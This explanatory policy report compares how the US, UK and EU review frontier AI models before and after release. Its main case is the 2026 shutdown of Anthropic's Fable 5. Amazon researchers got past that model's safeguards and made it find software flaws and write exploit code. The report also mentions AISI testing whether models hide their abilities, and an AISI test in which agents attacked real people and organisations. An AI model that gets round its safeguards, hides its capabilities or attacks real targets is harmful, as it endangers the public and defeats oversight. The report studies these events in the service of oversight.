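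A centre that depends on a supporter in the White House has to start again when that person leaves, and the new arrangement soon lost one of its two supervisors. On 19 November the White House said that Cairncross was stepping down. Hot Air's *White House Cybersecurity Official Is Out* (2026) reports conflicting explanations. One administration official said that he did not want to serve another two years, while a source close to the White House said that the president had backed firing him for his weak cyber credentials. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that he had no cyber experience when he took the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is taking over in an acting role.

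### Britain also dropped "Safety"

Britain made a similar change four months before the United States. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

Even so, the range of tests remained wide. AISI still studies how persuasive chatbots are and whether models hide their abilities, and its work on GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model stays within its instructions. The subjects that lost priority were mostly fairness and expression. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the American approach of treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

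AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and it too depends on developers agreeing to hand over their models, but it is much better funded than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer, which counts the loan, says AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

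| Function | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements: two developers in 2024, five by May 2026 | Voluntary agreements, with no power to demand a model |
| Subjects tested | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, plus the capabilities and hidden flaws of foreign models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, safeguards, persuasion and the behaviour of agents, but no focus on bias or free speech |
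| Publication | Public assessments until June 2026, then a halt | Regular reports, including one on 1 December 2026 |
| Independence | Part of NIST, with an acting director and senior staff who reportedly answer to the White House | Part of the government, with a technology chief who also advises the prime minister |
| Funding | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |

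The row on independence is the surprising one, because AISI is also close to government leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In Transformer's assessment, AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. So the supporters of the White House move are right that access to a national leader can help a testing body. But AISI also kept publishing, and in the summer of 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and organisations. Disclosing that failure gives outsiders some reason to trust its other findings.

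Transformer also compares the findings that developers credit to each institute. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Either a shortage of staff at CAISI or a habit of keeping findings inside government could explain the difference. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which OpenAI publicised, shows that its testers can find serious flaws.

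### Competitiveness, security or politics?

Competitiveness policy explains only some of what went wrong at the American centre. It accounts for the 2025 name, the attention to foreign models and the instruction to resist regulation abroad, and it probably helps explain why the agreements remained voluntary, but the testing continued.

Security officials were behind the halt in publication, not advocates of faster innovation. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluating models, and some of their colleagues saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of the process. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of Trump's main AI advisers, represented the competitiveness side. He warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

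OpenAI asked officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more resources. OpenAI has a stake in this because it wants to release models quickly. Companies had worked with CAISI for years, and a process run by security agencies might delay their products for reasons they can't see or dispute. Still, OpenAI's support shows that a developer worried about delay can prefer a strong civilian tester.

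The secrecy may even hurt competitiveness. In August 2026 five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its sudden limits on access to American models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their argument that a "black-box" process could drive customers at home and abroad towards Chinese models. The senators did not ask about CAISI's missing reports, but their reasoning applies to those too. A foreign bank choosing between an American and a Chinese model would find a public government assessment useful, and CAISI used to publish such assessments.

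The four-day directorship seems to have been political, since it grew out of a feud with one company. Congress is largely responsible for the small budget.

Britain is the closest thing to a control case. Its government also moved its institute from safety towards security, but without silencing or underfunding it. This shows that a new mandate need not bring secrecy and unstable leadership. One comparison can't settle the question, though, because the two systems of government differ and most of the leading models AISI tests come from American companies, so a bad result does less harm to British industry.

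### Putting the centre into law

Several members of Congress want to make the centre harder to sideline by giving it a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has called for making it a permanent unit within NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's current responsibilities into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Lawmakers had prepared amendments to authorise more, but a House rule blocked the amendments because the appropriations committee had capped the amount at $20 million.

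Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let CAISI do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The larger benefit would be stability, because skilled testers have less reason to join an office that the next commerce secretary could abolish or assign other work.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but not follow its recommendations. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override state laws too broadly, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

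Some lawmakers doubt that the centre belongs in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. That purpose can conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. They have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputers, or to the State Department or the Pentagon. The Pentagon would bring military knowledge, but the move would put a civilian tester inside an institution built around secrecy. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority.

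A statute could fix the centre's duties and make the centre harder for a president to ignore. It would restore the public reports only if it required publication, and it would give the testers a right to see a model only if it required developers to provide one. Until Congress passes such a law, American review before release depends on what the companies agree to and what the White House asks for.

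## How does the voluntary US review before release work?

From October 2023 to January 2025, American developers were legally required to tell the government about their largest models. President Biden imposed this requirement in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. It applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

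Officials got information under the rule, but it did not entitle them to test a model themselves or delay its release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After that, the government had access to unreleased models mainly through its testing institute's voluntary agreements.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, replaced the compulsory report with an invitation to hand over the model. A reviewer can learn more from the model than from a report, but a company can refuse to provide it. Under Biden's order, a company could count training operations to find out whether it was covered, even before training had finished. That count is a crude guide to danger because better training methods can produce a capable model below the threshold. Trump's order instead relies on measured hacking ability, which is closer to the harm, but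 a developer can't look up the threshold because it is classified.

### The cancelled signing

Mondaq attributes the policy change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials considered several responses. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in early May they were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

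Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* recounts that technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony when he withdrew it over worries about competitiveness. He signed the final version twelve days later without a ceremony, PBS reported. The White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

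The effect of Trump's objection is harder to establish. The signed order does not require the Pentagon to test the models that governments use, but officials may have dropped that idea before 21 May. The clause against licensing addresses the concern about competitiveness, though the withdrawn draft may have included one too. Officials were apparently still discussing their legal authority on 24 May, the date of a seven-page draft that the government has refused to release.

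### From benchmark to trusted partners

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security lead the work. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Homeland Security acts through its cyber defence agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, whose institute had already tested dozens of models, has only a consulting role.

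These departments develop the classified cyber benchmark and the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its result without learning how the agency reached it.

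A developer can choose to ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model). The developer and the government also together select trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should have access to covered models where appropriate.

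Officials use this review to identify the models that attackers would most want, and then help defenders use them first. The partners' role shows that this purpose differs from that of a safety approval, and a model could complete the whole process without anyone deciding that it was safe to release. The order also creates a clearinghouse, known as GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

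The clause that rules out preclearance also rules out mandatory licences and permits, but it applies only to section 3. A later provision preserves every agency's other legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

### Thirty days before what?

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but many summaries do not. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, places the 30 days before a model's public release, and other reporters write only "before release".

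Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Officials could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public. Under the common misreading, they would get it on 2 March, a day after the banks and power companies, so they would not have the model in time to help choose those partners.

The correct reading gives officials more time before the public release, but it guarantees very little. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. The order also sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's. If a developer skips the partner stage or uses a model only internally, officials have no date to count back from.

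### Seven unpublished pages

The departments turned section 3 into a framework by the deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but would not reveal the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The seven-page document is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to a government letter in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarised the letter in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

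The largest developers saw the draft first. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. On 4 August the White House went through the text with a larger group, which Forlini's sources say included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies. However, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. Both accounts can be true if officials invited only a few small firms.

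US allies seem to have had no better access to the framework's details than the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. This matters to Britain because its institute tests many of the same models.

Everything else about the framework's contents comes from leaks collected in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as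 possible, and officials from different parts of the administration would reportedly run the review.

If the leaks are accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order covers both closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. The order also counts only cyber capabilities, while the "national security risks" mentioned in the leaks could include biological or chemical weapons. The second difference may only be loose wording by someone who heard a briefing.

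It is unclear whose employees one reported rule would restrict. Companies would have to keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff could lose some access to their model during the review. That would be unusual, since most rules barely address internal use. But the order asks for insider-risk protections when the government has access, so the rule could just as well refer to federal employees.

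### Has any model gone through it?

Companies were already cooperating with the government on several models before the date on the framework. The administration worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases therefore don't show that the new process works.

The best evidence of actual use is in the lawsuit. The government's index of withheld records lists 28 items, mostly emails, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to "a covered model". They are dated from 25 June to 17 September. Some date from after July, so officials were clearing partners well after they had finished the framework. But the index doesn't name the models, and clearing a partner is a different step from testing, so the records don't establish that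 any model has gone through a 30-day review.

The government says it is withholding the partners' names because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. In the joint choice of partners, then, it appears that developers propose customers and officials clear them. If a developer needs this clearance before it can give a customer early access, it has accepted something close to a permission requirement for that stage, even though it volunteered for the process.

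### The dispute over publication

Protect Democracy Project asked for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch now chooses, without any legal authority, which companies may release their products and which customers get access. The index contains some support for the claim about customers, but the claim about release goes further than the order, which rules out a compulsory permit.

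The argument about legal authority depends on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. A president needs little authority to let agencies accept what companies freely offer, but much more to make companies take part. When asked for records of the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to the draft order of 24 May but withheld it, partly as privileged legal advice.

On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and claimed that it could not release even parts of them. For the framework itself, it cited several grounds, including the exemption for national security secrets, and warned of "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, defending the decision not to publish: that the administration need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. The order classifies the benchmarking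 process but not the framework. Officials may have added sensitive material to the framework, or classified it later. When Bot Mutiny reported on the letter in early November, it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

More than two dozen groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They want the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, though they accept that it may have good reasons to withhold some passages. They also point out that Congress is writing laws on frontier AI without knowing how the administration's process works.

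Secrecy has a purpose. If the benchmark were public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which hacking skills worry American officials most. A public list of partners would show thieves who has early access to a dangerous model and reveal each company's customers to its competitors. TechRadar reports that the White House defends the secrecy by saying that national security tests could contain classified information.

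These are good reasons to hide test questions, thresholds and names, but much weaker reasons to hide who conducts the review, how long a company should expect it to take, or how a company can challenge a result. Developers need that information to decide whether to take part, and it is of almost no use to a hostile government.

### Who is outside the review?

The order covers only cyber capabilities, which is its most obvious gap. The testing institute's separate agreements with developers partly fill this gap, since the institute also examines biological and chemical risks. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that the framework, judging by the leaks, does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. That criticism is also fair of the order, although cyber capability was the most urgent problem in June 2026 and a narrow process was easier to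 build in 60 days.

The apparent exclusion of open-weight models is more troubling. Developers can't recall weights once they are published, so review before release is most valuable for these models. Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But a voluntary American scheme would be unlikely to reach those developers. In practice, the US loses the chance to examine powerful open-weight models from American companies before release.

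The exclusion spares developers a possible delay of weeks, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But it could also hurt them, because hospitals and banks may prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though the government hasn't approved them. A small company that can't read the rules also can't prepare for the review or tell customers why its model wasn't reviewed. Few small developers are likely to build a model above the threshold soon, so the damage to their reputation may matter more to them than not being able to read the rules.

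### How voluntary is it?

The case for a voluntary review is partly practical. Trump could set one up in two months without Congress, and officials can move a threshold quickly as models improve, whereas a legal definition might be out of date by the time it took effect. Companies may also be more open about a model's weaknesses with a partner than with an authority that can block a release. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction" and welcomed that it was voluntary, but he worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

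The Congressional Research Service says that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

Others doubt that companies are free to say no. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) argues that secret thresholds and a 30-day window amount to a gate. The events of June give this argument some support, because a company that had watched them would think carefully before refusing an invitation. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions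 while Anthropic was still negotiating the return of its models.

Pressure of this kind gets companies to take part, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. A developer that can't read the threshold can't tell whether it has done enough, and it may hold a model back to please officials who never asked it to. A company with good political connections may feel free to ignore the invitation. A published duty would be formally more burdensome, but companies might find it easier to work under.

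On 29 September six companies made further voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on internal controls and outside audits. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set their first deadlines, agreeing to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The accord could improve what companies do before they approach the government, but it doesn't replace the framework or make it public.

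### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October, Mingyan Liu proposed two fixes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that would keep the process voluntary and the benchmark secret. She first points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Several agencies build the benchmark and the NSA director must consult others, but all of them are inside the government and the director makes the final decision. The NSA also has its own uses for AI. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The agency that decides whether a model's hacking skills are dangerous may therefore want to use those skills itself. Few other offices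 have the expertise to judge them, which is a reason both to keep the NSA involved and to have someone check its work.

Liu would give that job to federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

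She concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centres already work for the Pentagon. That work also weakens her proposal, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A centre that relies on Pentagon contracts would be much less independent of the NSA, which it would be checking, than of OpenAI. It could still find technical errors, such as a test that understates a model's capabilities because the token limit is too low. It would be less likely to tell its main customer that the threshold was in the wrong place. An assessor that answered to another department, or also reported to Congress, would be better placed to do that.

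She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. For example, any company that runs part of the electricity grid and can keep the model secure might qualify. A rural utility could then see whether it qualified and what it would have to improve, and a rejected applicant could ask which condition it had failed. NIST could publish the criteria without naming any partners, revealing anything about the benchmark or lengthening the review.

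## What happened when the US government acted after release?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Anthropic released one model in two versions. By Friday night nobody could use either version. Claude Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for helping defenders find flaws in their own software. Claude Fable 5 had gone on general sale with much stronger safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic planned to send cybersecurity and biology questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

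### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

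White House officials asked the NSA to check whether users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, and the agency replied that they could, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down, with no details of the threat. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including people living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

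Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out by about 10 pm. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his second letter exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

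Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had in effect required approval of Fable 5 after its release, although the June order had ruled out compulsory approval before release.

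### How export law became an off switch

The European Union has the legal power to withdraw AI models from its market. The United States had no law written for that purpose, so Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

Officials usually publish a list of controlled goods and technologies, and companies check whether their products are on it. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He combined the letter with the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

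In the last step, which was new, Lutnick treated letting a foreigner use the model over the internet as giving that person the technology. Every foreign customer then needed a licence. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so the export rule cut off Americans too.

That last step is also the weakest in law. Users receive the model's answers but never see its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the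 department lacks that power.

Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The risk is real, and Anthropic has complained about it. But the export rules for software, a close parallel, weaken this argument. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as a deemed export, but handing over the finished program doesn't, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source.

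The licence requirement's worldwide reach was also odd. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere, including those from close allies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The controls ended a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to rule on them.

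The method was fast partly because few people had to agree to it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

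Export controls would not have worked on a model with published weights, which nobody can recall.

### The case for acting, and the reply

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had warned against overzealous testing, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. Sacks argued that a way past them was serious by definition.

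This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. On 12 June, nobody in government could be sure how much further the technique would go, and waiting would have given attackers more time to find it.

Some officials also distrusted Anthropic over who had access to an earlier Mythos model. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspicions about Chinese access were part of the reason for the directive. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about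 Fable.

It matters which reason weighed most, because each calls for a different remedy. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not change who had access to Mythos. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official gave another reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic couldn't do that for the government.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. When it later tested this, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic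 had ever refused to fix the problem.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, so outside support matters. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The letter went out on 14 June, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories asked the government to lift the directive and wrote that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos versions could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

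They also worried about defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. Stamos told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

On the public evidence, Anthropic and the security experts are more convincing about this technique. If a weaker model can do the same job, removing Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker. The government's uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days while its experts repeated the tests, but it is a poor reason for one of nearly three weeks. It is an even poorer reason for shutting off Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

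Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, and no public evidence proves it. But Jassy had warned Bessent about every company's models, and only Anthropic got a letter.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist others. The change also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging.

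When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8. In the company's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws. If those tests were sound, the fix closed a gap in Fable's safeguards but did little to limit what attackers could do.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both accounts may be accurate, since testers can think safeguards are strong and still want one weakness fixed. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments that same month, and outsiders have had to rely on these two accounts.

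Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials at first insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible, and Anthropic had warned at launch that they probably were. The government eventually accepted a lower standard. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint work.

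Anthropic began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. Officials and Anthropic had no shared scale on 12 June, so they could look at the same demonstration and disagree about whether it was an emergency.

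### Would an earlier review have caught it?

Fable 5 had already been through a review before launch. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers worked together in the preceding weeks and spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them found the narrower technique that Amazon later reported.

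Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the launch. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the June order. That complaint is strange because the process was voluntary and didn't exist yet, and officials had until August to set it up. If Anthropic had handed over the model on the day Trump signed the order and officials had used the full 30 days, the company could have released it on 2 July, a day after Fable 5 came back.

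Even a finished framework might have missed the problem. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, and everyone already agreed that the model behind Fable was very capable at hacking. The dispute was about whether the safeguards would hold, which the order doesn't require officials to test. Anthropic's later promise to hand over the safeguards along with the model would fill that gap.

The order's trusted partners may have offered a better chance. Amazon, one of the first members of Glasswing, would have been an obvious choice for early access. Its researchers found the bypass within about two days of the public launch, so they might well have found it before release if they had received Fable 5 with its safeguards in place. Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about how serious it was, but they would have done so before customers depended on the model.

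### Eighteen days offline or thirty days of waiting

A company can plan around a launch delayed by a review of up to 30 days. The 18 days offline were shorter, but a sudden withdrawal breaks products that customers have already built on the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to check whether their software was still sending requests to the model.

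Suppose a day offline does ten times as much harm as a day's delay. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 then did as much harm as 180 days of delay. A review that delayed every launch by 30 days would offset the harm from those delays if it prevented one such withdrawal in every six launches. If officials did most of their work alongside the developer's own testing and added only five days, preventing one withdrawal in every 36 launches would be enough. The factor of ten is invented, and the calculation leaves out any attacks that a review might prevent.

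Fable 5 was publicly available for only about three days, so the lack of a known attack in that time is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had stayed online. A single withdrawal also isn't enough to estimate how often the government would order another.

The case shows that a government can cut off every user's access to a hosted model within five hours of sending a letter, even after its own testers have examined the safeguards. The fight over Fable may also have helped delay GPT-5.6's public release, but how much is unclear because officials were still working out how to implement the June order.

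## What must a developer show before release in the European Union, and what has the competitiveness agenda changed?

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on frontier models since 2 August 2026. A developer selling in Europe doesn't need permission to release a model, but it must find the dangers itself, reduce them and be able to prove that it did. If the work was poor, the Act lets the Commission fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model.

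### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those with frontier capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure before training ends, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has them. President Biden's revoked order used a threshold ten times as high. The Commission can also put a model in this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

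Developers can roughly estimate the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. Doubling the number of weights raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so the Commission can learn about a model before it exists. The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may disagree.

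Like the threshold in Biden's order, the EU's compute threshold can miss a capable model that falls below it. As computing gets cheaper, it also covers more models that are far from the frontier. The Commission can correct both errors, because it can designate a model below the threshold and can change the threshold without a full new law.

### Duties without a permit

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four duties in Article 55. A developer must test its model for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical attack. The second duty, as worded in RGPD's *Article 55*, covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a detail that became important in autumn 2026.

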